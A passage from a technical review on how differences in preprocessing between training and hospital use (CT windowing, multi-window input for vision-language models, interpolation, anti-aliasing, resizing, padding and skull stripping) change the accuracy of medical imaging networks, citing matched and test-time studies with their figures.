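*Evaluation of techniques to improve a deep learning algorithm* describes a haemorrhage algorithm trained on 21,744 head CTs from Canada, the United States and Brazil and tested on 491 from India. The precision score rose from 0.77 to 0.93 with windowed input and other preprocessing. The improved version also had a second network that linked neighbouring slices, so the result doesn't show how much windowing contributed.

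Far fewer studies change the preprocessing at test time. The clearest result is still the drop in AUC that Tixier and colleagues measured when they omitted windowing, but their classifier was not a neural network.

Abboud and Kadoury (2023), in *Impact of train- and test-time Hounsfield unit window variation on CT segmentation*, varied the window during both training and testing for networks that outline liver lesions. They noted that the choice of window level and width is partly subjective, despite general guidelines. Østmo and colleagues write that work with this design shows window selection matters for segmentation. The matched comparisons above do not show how a wrong window affects haemorrhage and lung models, so a hospital that suspects one has to measure the effect on its own model.

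### Training with varied windows

A developer can make a network less sensitive to the window by varying the window during training. Østmo and colleagues call their version random windowing. For some training images, software draws a new level, width or both from a set range, then uses them to clip and scale the original HU values. At test time, the software uses one fixed window.

Many pipelines instead clip first and then randomly change the brightness or contrast, which cannot restore the differences that clipping removed. If an injected contrast agent has made the liver brighter than the top of the window, clipping sets every liver voxel to 1, and darkening the image only makes the liver a uniform grey. Shifting the window up before clipping preserves the differences within the liver.

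The team trained networks on one liver CT collection and tested them on three others:

| Training method | HepaticVessel (303 scans) | CRLM (197 scans) | HCC-TACE (104 scans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intensity changes | 0.507 | 0.600 | 0.305 |
| nnU-Net's brightness and contrast changes | 0.544 | 0.606 | 0.373 |
| Random windowing | 0.566 | 0.617 | 0.393 |

The figures are Dice scores for the tumours. Random windowing scored significantly higher on all three collections, although it beat nnU-Net's method by only 0.01 to 0.02. In a related experiment on HepaticVessel, random windowing raised the share of tumours found from 0.735 with a fixed window to 0.785, but extra false positives lowered precision from 0.624 to 0.597.

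These tests used the intended window throughout, so they measured tolerance of different scans but not of a wrong window. Under the windowing formula, adding 20 HU to every voxel has exactly the same effect on the output as lowering the window level by 20 HU, so a network that has learned to tolerate one should also tolerate the other.

The protection has limits. The best results came from shifts in level and changes in width of 60 to 80 HU, which are far too small to cover a switch from a liver window to the full CT range. Performance was also poorer on scans without contrast agent, which include most emergency head CTs.

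Varying the window can worsen performance when the hospital's scans closely resemble the training scans. *Stochastic Tissue Window Normalization of Deep Learning on CT* (2019) compared a fixed soft-tissue window, no window and a randomly varied window on six datasets. The varied window did worse than the other two when training and test scans came from the same scanner and population, but generally did better when the disease or the contrast agent differed.

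### Vision-language models with three-window input

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Many of these models inherit an image encoder designed for 8-bit colour photographs, so developers have to fit CT scans into three channels of 256 levels. MedGemma 1.5, an open medical model from Google, gives each channel its own window. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists the ranges, from which the other columns follow:

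| Channel | Range (HU) | Step per grey level | Brain at 35 HU | Blood at 65 HU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −1024 to 1024 | 8 HU | 132 | 136 |
| Green | −135 to 215 | 1.4 HU | 124 | 146 |
| Blue | 0 to 80 | 0.3 HU | 112 | 207 |

Most of the contrast between brain and blood is in the blue channel. Suppose a hospital's software exports an ordinary greyscale brain image, in which each pixel has the same value in all three channels. Blood then has a red value of 207, which in the training images corresponded to about 640 HU, the density of bone.

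Reversing the colour order does more harm. OpenCV loads colour images in blue, green, red order, so programmers have to convert them for models that expect red first. Without the conversion, the model receives blood's blue value of 136 as its red value, which corresponds to normal brain tissue at 43 HU. The same mistake has no effect on a greyscale image, so a test with X-rays would not reveal it.

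The required windows can change between model versions. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the first version's red channel had a level of −100 and a width of 2250, which covers −1225 to 1025 HU. The other two channels were the same as in version 1.5. Lung tissue at −850 HU has a red value of 0.17 with the old window and 0.08 with the new one. An engineer who upgrades the model but keeps the old preprocessing code would introduce a mismatch in the channel that matters most for lungs.

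The upgrade also shows how later training can compensate for such a change. Google kept the first version's image encoder fixed and trained only the language part on the new CT data. The encoder received a slightly different red channel than before, but the language part could adapt to the encoder's altered output.

There is little evidence on how much a different window changes these models' answers. *XGLASS* (2026), a method for choosing the most relevant slices of a chest CT, offers an indirect test. The researchers showed individual slices to the first version of MedGemma and to Lingshu, another medical vision-language model, and asked whether a given abnormality was visible. In the main experiments, they used a different window for each of the three colour channels: a wide lung window, a soft-tissue window, and a window for the mediastinum and fluid. They then repeated the test with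 a single window of −1024 to 1024 HU in all three channels.

Choosing slices with *XGLASS* improved both models' results with either kind of image. With the single wide window and 30 chosen slices, the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.414 for MedGemma and 0.441 for Lingshu. This supports the slice-selection method, but many of the models' answers could still have differed between the two kinds of image, some changing from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Neither set of images matched MedGemma's own windows, so the experiment had no correctly prepared baseline.

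Other models use different ranges. *When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses a chest CT model whose native window is −1150 to 350 HU. A hospital that runs this model alongside MedGemma has to prepare each scan twice, because the chest CT model's single-channel input assigns the same value to everything above 350 HU.

Three-window input can be worth the added complexity. *Representation geometry shapes task performance in vision-language modeling for CT enterography* (2026), a study of 1,074 bowel scans, found that it mattered more for classification than covering a larger part of the body. This result helps developers choose an input format, but it does not show how much harm supplying the wrong one causes.

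Some newer systems no longer fix the window in the code. *RadAgent* (2026) describes an AI agent that interprets chest CTs by calling software tools. One tool applies a lung, bone, abdomen or mediastinum preset and can save slices as 8-bit PNG files, which the agent can pass to a separate model that answers questions about them. If the agent picks the lung preset, that model receives images in which each gray level covers about 6 HU and all values above 150 HU look the same, whatever the question.

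*ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for medical imaging agents, lets the model choose among six ways of preparing a slice, including a lung window, a soft-tissue window and raw 16-bit values. Ten models succeeded on 0 to 25% of tasks that required them to find and outline a lesion themselves, compared with 69 to 100% when a simulated detector supplied the finding. These scores depend on both how the model prepared the image and how well it read it, so they do not show how many failures a better window would have prevented. To reproduce an agent's answer, a hospital would have to record which window the agent chose for each slice.

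## Resampling and resizing

Resampling puts a scan on a new pixel grid, whereas windowing changes only the pixel values. A scan may need resampling because the network requires every input to have the same voxel spacing, the same array shape, or both. Two pipelines can use different grids, or use the same grid but compute different values for it.

### Interpolation methods

A new grid point usually falls between old ones, so software estimates its value from neighbouring points. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest value. Linear interpolation (bilinear in two dimensions, trilinear in three) averages the surrounding values, giving more weight to closer ones. Spline interpolation fits a smooth curve through the old values and takes the new value from it.

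In this example, a row of voxels crosses from brain at 40 HU into skull at 1000 HU. The table uses the Catmull–Rom spline, which is common and needs only the four nearest values.

| Method | New point midway between the last two brain voxels | New point a quarter of the way from brain to skull |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 40 HU | 40 HU |
| Linear | 40 HU | 280 HU |
| Cubic spline | −20 HU | 235 HU |

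The value of −20 HU is an overshoot. At a midpoint, this spline gives the four nearest values weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, which yields (−40 + 360 + 360 − 1000) / 16 = −20, even though the voxels on both sides measure 40. With a window of 0 to 80 HU, that point turns black instead of mid-grey. The spline therefore adds a dark rim just inside the skull, where some haemorrhages collect. A network trained on linearly interpolated scans had no examples of this rim in its training data. The documentation for *torch.nn.functional.interpolate* in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, warns that cubic interpolation can overshoot in this way.

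Segmentation labels need nearest-neighbour interpolation because their numbers are codes. If 0 means background, 1 liver and 2 tumour, linear interpolation halfway between background and tumour gives 1, which labels the point as healthy liver.

As described earlier, changing the interpolation method was enough to degrade Tixier and colleagues' tumour classifier. For CT and MRI segmentation, studies that change only the interpolation method at test time seem to be rare, and most of the evidence concerns voxel spacing.

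### Where a pixel's centre lies

Software also needs a rule for aligning the old and new grids. Suppose an axis has N old samples and M new ones, both numbered from 0. If the outer edges of the two grids coincide, new sample i lies at position (i + ½) × N/M − ½ on the old grid. If the centres of the first and last samples coincide, it lies at i × (N − 1)/(M − 1). For linear and cubic interpolation, PyTorch uses the first rule by default and the second if `align_corners` is true.

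The two rules agree in the middle of the scan and differ most at its ends. If a pipeline expands a head CT from 32 slices, 5 mm apart, to 160 slices, the two rules' positions for the first new slice differ by 2 mm. The new slices are 1 mm apart under the first rule and 0.97 mm apart under the second. If software expands the scan with one rule and maps the network's outline back with the other, the outline will be up to 2 mm out of place near the top of the head.

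Even nearest-neighbour interpolation depends on the rule that maps output pixels to input pixels. PyTorch's `nearest` mode reproduces a known OpenCV bug so that older code keeps working, and `nearest-exact` corrects it. When reducing an image fourfold, `nearest` reads pixels 0, 4 and 8 along each axis, while `nearest-exact` reads pixels 2, 6 and 10.

### Anti-aliasing and the missing calcification

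Bilinear interpolation normally computes each new pixel from only the original pixels immediately around it, so shrinking an image substantially leaves most of the original pixels unused. Fine detail then disappears or turns into false patterns, an effect called aliasing. Anti-aliasing prevents this by averaging over a wider area before reducing the resolution.

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, explain that the averaging filter should widen as the reduction grows. They shrank 300 photographs of faces with different functions and then enlarged them again. Images shrunk with an adaptive filter, which widens in this way, were closer to the originals than those shrunk with a fixed one, and the gap grew with the reduction. At a 64-fold reduction, fixed filters did little better than picking single pixels.

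A pipeline might shrink a mammogram fourfold in each direction, so that each new pixel replaces a block of 16. In this example, the background has a stored value of 2000, and a calcification fills one pixel with a value of 2400. PyTorch's default rule places each new point at the centre of its block, where bilinear interpolation without anti-aliasing averages the four middle pixels and ignores the other 12.

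| | Bilinear without anti-aliasing | Area averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Calcification in one of the 4 middle pixels | 2100 (a quarter of its contrast) | 2025 (one sixteenth) |
| Calcification in one of the 12 outer pixels | 2000 (it vanishes) | 2025 (one sixteenth) |

A one-pixel shift between two mammograms can therefore make the same calcification appear or disappear. Calcifications of 2 × 2 pixels still vanish in 7 of 16 positions, but those at least 3 pixels wide in both directions always leave a trace. Comparing the average brightness of the two outputs would not reveal the difference, because the mean contrast over all 16 positions is 25 grey levels with either method.

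A mismatch in either direction can cause missed calcifications. If a network trained on area-averaged images has learned to flag spots 20 levels above the background, it will miss three-quarters of these calcifications in images resized without anti-aliasing. If a network trained without anti-aliasing flags spots 50 levels above the background, it will miss all of them in area-averaged images. Adding anti-aliasing at the hospital would therefore make this second network perform worse, even though it would improve the image.

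Libraries differ in whether they apply anti-aliasing by default. According to the documentation for PyTorch's `Resize` function, this difference may significantly change a network's performance. PyTorch's `interpolate` function applies anti-aliasing only if the programmer requests it, and doesn't offer it for trilinear interpolation. A developer who wants it for a CT volume has to blur the volume first or use area averaging.

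### Resolution and blur in fracture detection

The same fourfold reduction without anti-aliasing also erases a one-pixel-wide fracture line in half of its possible positions if the line runs parallel to the image's edge. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, the scaphoid fracture study mentioned earlier, tested a fixed network on 640 wrist X-rays, 295 of them with a fracture. In the resizing tests, the researchers shrank the whole X-ray, cropped it to the scaphoid, and enlarged the crop to 240 × 240 pixels, the network's input size. The counts below follow from the study's published rates.

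| Change to the test images | Accuracy | Fractures found (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 269 | 25 |
| Resized to 1,400 pixels wide | 89.4% | 260 | 33 |
| Resized to 1,000 pixels wide | 86.7% | 257 | 47 |
| Resized to 600 pixels wide | 81.7% | 266 | 88 |
| Resized to 400 pixels wide | 71.9% | 270 | 155 |
| Strongest blur | 72.0% | 248 | 132 |
| Different conversion from 12 to 8 bits | 91.9% | 269 | 26 |

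Resolution and blur reduced accuracy the most, while the different pixel-value conversion barely reduced it. At a width of 400 pixels, the network found as many fractures as before but wrongly flagged fractures in 45% of the normal wrists. A hospital that monitored only missed fractures would not notice the problem.

The original X-rays were mostly 1,000 to 1,600 pixels wide, so resizing them to 1,400 pixels removed little detail and even enlarged some of them. The network still made 17 more errors, which suggests that an extra round of interpolation can reduce accuracy by itself. A mild Gaussian blur, with a standard deviation of one pixel, had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to 84.2%. Interpolation methods differ in how much they blur, so the choice of method could affect a network this sensitive to blur, although the study did not test this.

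The study also simulated doctors taking screenshots when they cannot get the original file. Accuracy was 86.3% with screenshots of 900 × 1,050 pixels and 82.8% with screenshots of 550 × 780 pixels from the same viewer. The researchers suggest zooming in on the bone before taking the screenshot.

### Resampling to a fixed voxel spacing

A convolutional network processes a fixed number of voxels at a time and has no information about their size in millimetres. A nodule 10 mm across spans 20 voxels at a spacing of 0.5 mm but 10 at 1 mm. *FastSurferVINN* (2021) notes that a network trained on several voxel sizes must learn to recognise the same structure at each apparent size, which uses part of its capacity.

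Many pipelines avoid this by resampling every scan to one spacing. The new number of samples along an axis is the old number multiplied by the old spacing and divided by the new spacing, so 32 slices 5 mm apart become 160 slices 1 mm apart. *Parameter-Efficient 3D Segmentation of Liver and Liver tumors* (2026) used 131 CTs with slice thicknesses from 0.7 to 5 mm and resampled them all to 1.5 mm spacing in every direction, so that a block of voxels always covered the same amount of tissue.

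Resampling also smooths the image. If neighbouring voxels have independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 HU, a new voxel midway between them has noise of about 7 HU, while one that coincides with an old voxel keeps 10 HU. *Physically Aware Radiomics Without Interpolation* (2026) found that numerical features from resampled CTs consistently gave poorer predictions than features from the original voxels. The stroke study *ISLA* (2026) states that making voxels the same size in all directions can cause substantial artefacts if the slices are much farther apart than the pixels. nnU-Net limits these artefacts by choosing a target spacing that can remain larger between slices.

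Matched comparisons give conflicting results on whether a common voxel spacing is best. *Towards Voxel Spacing Consistency for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reported better results after resampling to the median spacing than with the original spacing. *A Comprehensive Framework for Automated Segmentation of Perivascular Spaces in Brain MRI* (2024) compared four fixed spacings from 0.7 to 1 mm with a version that ignored voxel size, and the version that ignored voxel size generalised best. Perivascular spaces are narrow, fluid-filled channels around blood vessels, and smoothing can blur them into the surrounding tissue.

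### Networks tested at the wrong spacing

In *LatticeRank*, Yan, Zhuo and Xie (2026) trained a network to outline the hippocampus on MRI scans with 1 mm spacing, then resampled the test scans to larger gaps between slices. The average Dice score was 0.882 at 1 mm but 0.021 when the network received scans with slices 4 or 5 mm apart. At 5 mm, the hippocampus spans a fifth as many slices as in training.

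Some of that loss comes from missing detail, which no preprocessing can restore. When the team resampled the coarse scans back to 1 mm before passing them to the network, the score was 0.702. This suggests that lost detail accounts for the fall from about 0.88 to 0.70, and the wrong spacing for most of the rest. The split is approximate because the 0.702 score comes from a separate, longer training run.

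*Beyond Segmentation* (2026) separates the causes more cleanly, though its networks locate points instead of outlining organs. On CT scans, they find the coronary ostia, the openings from the aorta into the heart's own arteries. A network trained at 0.5 mm spacing began to fail when tested at 0.7 mm and missed every ostium at 1.5 mm. Networks trained and tested at the same spacing never failed, even at 1.5 mm, so the scans still contained enough detail. The paper concludes that the change in the anatomy's apparent size caused the failures.

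An engineer might introduce this mismatch to save time. In the same study, a spacing of 1 mm cut processing time per scan from 55.6 to 21.9 seconds. The paper advises developers who want this speed to train a new network at the coarser spacing instead of changing the spacing for an existing one.

Small differences in resolution can be enough to cause failure. *FastSurfer-HypVINN* (2023) tested networks that outline the hypothalamus and nearby structures in MRI scans. The training scans had 0.8 mm voxels, and the 15 test scans had 1 mm voxels. The plain network failed in every region, but a version that uses the voxel size to rescale image features inside the network continued to work well. The CT-RATE header error described earlier was a larger difference, changing the recorded slice spacing by a factor of two.

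Training on varied spacings offers partial protection. Yan and colleagues' own training method, which used spacings of 1 to 3 mm, raised the Dice score on the coarse scans from 0.021 to 0.379. The score reached only 0.067 when the training spacings went no higher than 2 mm. Resampling the scans back to 1 mm worked much better, with a score of 0.702.

### Stretching to a fixed shape

Many networks need input of a fixed height and width. Software can stretch an image to fit, which changes its proportions. It can also shrink the image evenly and pad the empty space, or crop part of the image.

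Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, measured the effect of this choice. They trained a network to outline the fetal head on hospital ultrasound images of 768 × 512 pixels, then tested it on images from a handheld probe. The handheld images were portrait, at 987 × 1,424 pixels, so resizing them to the network's format reduced the head's height relative to its width by more than half.

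The team ran the same five trained copies of the network on the same images from 18 patients and compared the results with same-day hospital measurements. The average head circumference was 312 mm.

| Method | Mean absolute difference | Standard deviation across the five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Stretching | 49.45 mm | 12.03 mm |
| Padding that kept the proportions | 16.59 mm | 0.57 mm |
| Padding to find the head, then cropping around it for a second pass | 16.12 mm | 0.62 mm |

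When the images were stretched, the software under-measured the circumference of every head. The network must have outlined the squashed heads badly, because the software reversed the stretch before fitting the ellipse, so a correct outline would have given the correct circumference. The paper instead attributes the error to a squashed head fitting a smaller ellipse.

The developers could not have found this fault with their own test images. Those images had the same proportions as the network's input, so stretching and padding gave identical results.

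Padding did not make the handheld probe equivalent to the hospital machines. Even with the best method, the error was 6.9 times the 2.34 mm that the network achieved on hospital images. Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the loss to preprocessing, apparently by comparing ratios, since stretching multiplied the error by 3 and the change of device multiplied it by 6.9. In millimetres, stretching accounts for 33 of the 47 mm increase in error. Part of the remaining gap came from the reference measurement, which used a different scan. The error was 10.48 mm when measured against manual outlines of the handheld images.

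### Padding and cropping

Padding an image requires choosing a fill value. Zero is a common choice, but on CT it is the value of water, not of the air around the patient. With a brain window of 0 to 80 HU, both appear black, so the mistake does no harm. With a lung window of −1350 to 150 HU, air becomes 0.23 and the padding 0.90 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the image has a bright border.

The amount of empty space in a scan can matter even if its value is correct. In *The LUMirage*, Jena, Chaudhari and Gee (2025) re-evaluated VFA, a leading network from the LUMIR competition in registration (aligning one scan with another). VFA was trained on brain volumes of 192 × 160 × 224 voxels. The re-evaluation used scans with the same 1 mm spacing but 208 × 256 × 256 voxels, about twice as many in total.

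VFA did much worse on these scans than the team expected, a result the paper calls a catastrophic failure. Cropping the scans to the size used in training significantly improved its performance on all four types of MRI tested. A hospital could cause the same failure by leaving out the cropping step.

Changing the axis orientation from RAS to LPS made no significant difference. This may be because the software flipped both scans in each pair, so they still matched each other. The result is therefore weak evidence about how orientation affects networks that interpret a single scan.

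Cropping can also cut off the structure the network needs. In the scaphoid study, moving the crop by up to 10% of its size reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 89.5%, and moving it by up to 20% reduced accuracy to 86.4%, probably because part of the bone fell outside the image. The head CT model with the 224-voxel cube, described at the start, faces a similar risk. At a spacing of 1 mm, the cube covers 224 mm, and a scan that includes the neck can be taller than that. A pipeline that crops around the centre of the scan may remove the top of the head, while one that crops downward from the top keeps it.

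## Skull stripping

Skull stripping removes non-brain tissue, such as the skull, scalp and eyes, from an MRI scan of the head. A program computes a brain mask, which is 1 at every voxel the program classifies as brain and 0 everywhere else. It then multiplies the image by the mask, so voxels inside the mask keep their values and all others become 0.

Developers skull-strip scans so that a network cannot base its answer on tissue unrelated to the question. For example, a child's skull thickness changes with age, so a network meant to estimate the age of a child's brain could use the skull instead. But stripping adds a program that processes the scan before the model does, and its mistakes carry over into the model's input. A stripped volume has the same array dimensions as the whole-head scan, so a missing, different or faulty mask raises no error.

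### How software finds the brain

Schulz, Dragendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Skull stripping tools in pediatric T2-weighted MRI scans*, describe how several common tools work. BET (Brain Extraction Tool) fits a surface to the brain from the inside:

1. It uses the image's histogram to choose a threshold that roughly separates the head from the background.
2. It calculates the head's centre of gravity, which lies near the middle of the brain.
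3. It fits a sphere to the head, halves the radius, and places a mesh of triangles on this smaller sphere.
4. It moves the corners of the triangles outward in small steps until they reach voxels darker than a threshold calculated for that area.

BET's last step relies on the change in brightness between the brain and the surrounding cerebrospinal fluid (CSF). CSF is dark on T1-weighted MRI but bright on T2-weighted MRI, so the same rule may stop at a different boundary. Users can also adjust the threshold, so two pipelines that both use BET may produce different masks.

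ROBEX, another older tool, uses a classifier to mark the voxels that probably lie on the brain's outline and a statistical model of brain shape to rule out unrealistic outlines. The final mask is a compromise between the two.

Newer tools learn the mask from examples. HD-BET runs five U-Nets on modified copies of the scan and combines the results. A U-Net is a network that first shrinks an image to recognise structures and then enlarges it to locate them. SynthStrip is also a U-Net. Its training started with only 80 T1-weighted scans, which were heavily altered during training. The alterations gave 46 anatomical regions random brightness values and deformed, blurred and cropped the images. Many of the resulting images were deliberately unrealistic, so that the network could not depend on one kind of MRI contrast.

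The tools also differ in what they include in the brain mask. SynthStrip keeps cerebrospinal fluid by default but has an option to remove it. Its version for children, d-SynthStrip, always removes it.

### What a wrong or missing mask changes

The table lists brightness values along a line from the white matter out to the scalp on a T1-weighted scan. The values are invented, but their order is typical.

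| Input | White matter | Cortex | CSF | Skull | Scalp fat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 100 | 70 | 25 | 10 | 130 |
| Mask that keeps CSF | 100 | 70 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask that removes CSF | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask that is too tight | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a network trained on skull-stripped scans receives whole heads, the input includes scalp fat brighter than anything in its training images. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that responds to a bright tumour may also respond to the scalp. The extra tissue can also change the brain's brightness after normalization, which is why some pipelines calculate the mean and standard deviation only inside the brain mask.

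Training scans can easily differ from hospital scans in skull stripping because many public datasets contain only stripped scans. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) used 17 public brain MRI datasets, seven of them already stripped. A developer who trains on such data cannot restore the removed tissue, but a hospital's scans still contain it.

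The reverse mismatch occurs if a network trained on whole heads receives stripped scans, perhaps because the hospital prepares one stripped volume for several models. Stripping removes the scalp and skull, along with any skull features the network had learned to use, and creates an artificial edge. In the table, brightness falls by 45 from cortex to CSF in the whole head, but by 70 at the edge of a mask that removes CSF.

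Switching to a different skull-stripping tool moves the edge of the brain mask. A loose mask leaves pieces of skull attached to the brain, while a tight one cuts away cortex. Tumours near the surface are at particular risk of being removed. A meningioma, for instance, grows from the membranes around the brain, so the mask may exclude part of it. The network then receives zeros in place of that part and cannot detect it.

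### The mask outline as a shortcut

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether networks use the edge that stripping creates. The study used 990 T1-weighted scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people, matched for age and sex. All the scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research collection. Software aligned every head to a standard template.

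The team prepared the scans in eight ways. They used either the whole head or the stripped brain, and either kept the normal grey levels or binarized the image at one of three thresholds, making every voxel black or white. The thresholds were percentages of the typical brightness of white matter. At the lowest, a stripped brain is little more than a silhouette of its mask. Higher thresholds also show the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, and then the area around the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

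For each kind of image, the team trained the same small network up to 30 times, using ten random divisions of the data and three sets of starting weights. The table shows the average accuracy:

| Image | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Normal grey levels | 71.12% | 81.63% |
| Binarized at 13.75% | 62.51% | 78.12% |
| Binarized at 27.5% | 72.74% | 79.57% |
| Binarized at 41.25% | 77.95% | 81.56% |

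Skull stripping raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on images with normal grey levels. Binarizing the stripped images removed all contrast between grey and white matter, yet accuracy fell by no more than 3.5 points. The networks therefore needed little information beyond the brain's shape.

Heat maps supported this explanation. The team made them by tracing the network's output back through its layers and assigning each voxel a share of it. For stripped scans, most of the output was assigned to voxels along the brain's boundary. These heat maps were fairly similar to those for the stripped silhouettes, with a correlation of 0.58, but their correlation with those for ordinary whole heads was only 0.13.

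Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks used the outline that stripping had introduced as a shortcut. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues.

The mask's outline does carry real information about Alzheimer's disease, however, because the disease shrinks the brain. Binarization can also expose this information without skull stripping, since whole heads binarized at the highest threshold reached 77.95%. The evidence that networks rely on shape is therefore stronger than the evidence that this reliance is a fault.

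Performance was stable across the different kinds of preprocessing only for stripped images, although the abstract describes it as stable in general. Accuracy on whole heads ranged from 62.51% to 77.95%. The team had also adjusted the network's size to suit stripped scans with normal grey levels, which may have widened the gap between stripped scans and whole heads.

This was a matched comparison, so it does not show how much accuracy would fall with a different mask. Still, if a network relies mainly on voxels along the outline, a tool that draws the outline 1 mm further in will change those voxels.

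### Other studies in which stripping raised accuracy

The same group had found a similar benefit in an earlier study. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, used 264 scans from 128 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 378 scans from 290 healthy people. They made the masks with BET and trained a separate network for each combination of stripping and alignment, so this was also a matched comparison. The figures are balanced accuracies, which give patients and healthy people equal weight:

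| Alignment to the template | Whole head | Skull-stripped | Whole head with guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.26% | 77.66% | 80.66% |
| Linear | 74.27% | 79.45% | 86.19% |
| Nonlinear | 77.61% | 82.13% | 83.50% |

A simple statistical model using only the volumes of the whole brain, grey matter and ventricles reached 82.00%, almost the same as the best network trained on stripped scans. This fits the later finding that such networks mainly use shape and volume.

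The last column shows a possible way to avoid stripping at the hospital. During training, the software computed a relevance heat map R for each scan and subtracted the sum of R × M from the usual training loss, where M is the brain mask. The total of R is fixed, so a network can lower its loss by moving relevance from the skull and scalp into the brain. The mask is used only in training, and the trained network takes whole-head scans, so a hospital would not have to reproduce the developers' stripping step.

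The study had no separate test set, and the team chose the best networks by their accuracy on the held-out scans, so its accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. A heat map that lies within the brain does not prove that the network uses medically sensible features there.

For brain tumours, the effect of stripping depended on where the test images came from. Majib, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images*, built 28 variants of a classifier that sorts MRI slices into three tumour types or no tumour. They tested the variants on 2,080 images from the public collections that had supplied the training data, and on 682 images from 40 patients at a hospital in Dhaka. They then compared raw images with images that they had stripped and cropped to remove the background:

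| Test set | Average accuracy, raw | Average accuracy, stripped and cropped | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | 99.10% | 98.02% | 19 → 41 |
| Dhaka hospital | 89.49% | 93.77% | 72 → 42 |

Majib and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on raw images partly relied on the skull, the image borders or patterns specific to a scanner or dataset. Like compression artefacts, these clues may be useless at a new hospital. In a separate test, there was only a weak trace of them in the background. A program used the darkest grey levels in the outer 10% of an image to identify which of nine collections the image came from. Its balanced accuracy was 16.89%, compared with 11.11% for guessing.

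The paper does not state whether the team retrained the classifiers on stripped images. If they did, the comparison was matched; otherwise, stripping was a test-time change, and the mismatch improved accuracy at the Dhaka hospital. Cropping also makes the brain larger in the frame, so stripping may not account for the whole effect. The agreement among 28 variants is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they all used the same six pretrained networks to extract features.

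### How much masks differ between tools

Schulz and colleagues ran seven tools on T2-weighted scans of 199 children under five at Hannover Medical School. Three of the seven were versions of SynthStrip and two were versions of HD-BET. A medical student outlined each brain by hand, and a specialist in children's brain imaging checked the outlines. The table covers the 162 scans that already had the study's standard voxel size:

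| Tool | Median Dice score | Lowest Dice score | Median share of the reference mask kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BET | 0.934 | 0.742 | 94.0% |
| ROBEX | 0.937 | 0.820 | 99.3% |
| HD-BET | 0.942 | 0.908 | 89.3% |
| HD-BET, fast version | 0.947 | 0.914 | 90.4% |
| SynthStrip | 0.963 | 0.935 | 94.3% |
| SynthStrip without CSF | 0.940 | 0.898 | 88.8% |
| d-SynthStrip | 0.960 | 0.912 | 93.2% |

ROBEX and HD-BET have similar Dice scores but make opposite errors. ROBEX keeps almost the whole brain along with some surrounding tissue, while HD-BET cuts off about a tenth of the reference mask, so replacing one with the other would noticeably move the edge of the brain mask. Part of the difference arises because the reference outlines include CSF, which lowers the score of any tool that deliberately removes it.

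A high Dice score can hide a substantial loss of cortex. Suppose a brain is a sphere with a volume of 1,200 ml and a radius of about 66 mm. A mask that is 1 mm too tight all the way round removes 4.5% of the volume but still has a Dice score of 0.977. At 2 mm too tight, the score is 0.954. The cortex is only about 2 to 4 mm thick, so a mask with a score above 0.95 could remove half or more of its thickness at the brain's outer surface.

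Errors clustered near the edges of the brain. Among the 50 best and 50 worst SynthStrip masks by Dice score, the top of the brain was incomplete in 96 of the 100, the tips of the temporal lobes in 63 and the cerebellum in 35. Part of the skull remained in 91.

Only 29 of the 100 masks fully included the pituitary gland and the nearby optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross. Schulz and colleagues warn that SynthStrip is therefore unsuitable for diagnosing problems such as pituitary tumours, one of the three tumour types in the Dhaka study. All the children in Hannover had normal brains, so the results do not show how the tools handle a tumour or a haemorrhage.

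A preprocessing mismatch can also affect the skull-stripping tool itself. The team also ran every tool on scans they had padded, contrast-enhanced, cleaned of artefacts and normalized. This preprocessing raised BET's median Dice score by 0.038 but lowered the scores of the SynthStrip versions by up to 0.054. The medians for all 199 scans ranged from 0.884 to 0.961 across both kinds of input, and from 0.934 to 0.961 with the better input for each tool.

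The order of stripping and resampling may also matter. SynthStrip's median score was 0.950 on the 37 scans the team had resampled and 0.963 on the others. The researchers recommend stripping first, but the two groups contained different children, so resampling may not explain the whole difference.

A tool's errors can also vary with the patient. BET's median score fell from 0.950 in children under one to 0.857 in four-year-olds, while SynthStrip did better in older children. A hospital that checked BET only on babies would miss this decline.

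### Changing the stripping tool for a trained model

Studies that report Dice scores compare masks, but a hospital needs to know how a different mask affects the model's output. Experiments that switch skull stripping on or off for a fixed model seem to be rare. A study of brain age comes closer, because its researchers had to replace the skull-stripping tool of a model trained by someone else.

Brain-age models estimate a person's age from a scan, and an estimate well above the person's real age may be a sign of disease. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce (2026), in *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, tested four published models on 1,634 people from four datasets. MASS, the stripping tool recommended for one of the models, DeepBrainNet, was not available, so they tried BET, SynthStrip and a complete implementation of DeepBrainNet from the software package ANTsPyNet. They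 chose BET because it gave the lowest average error.

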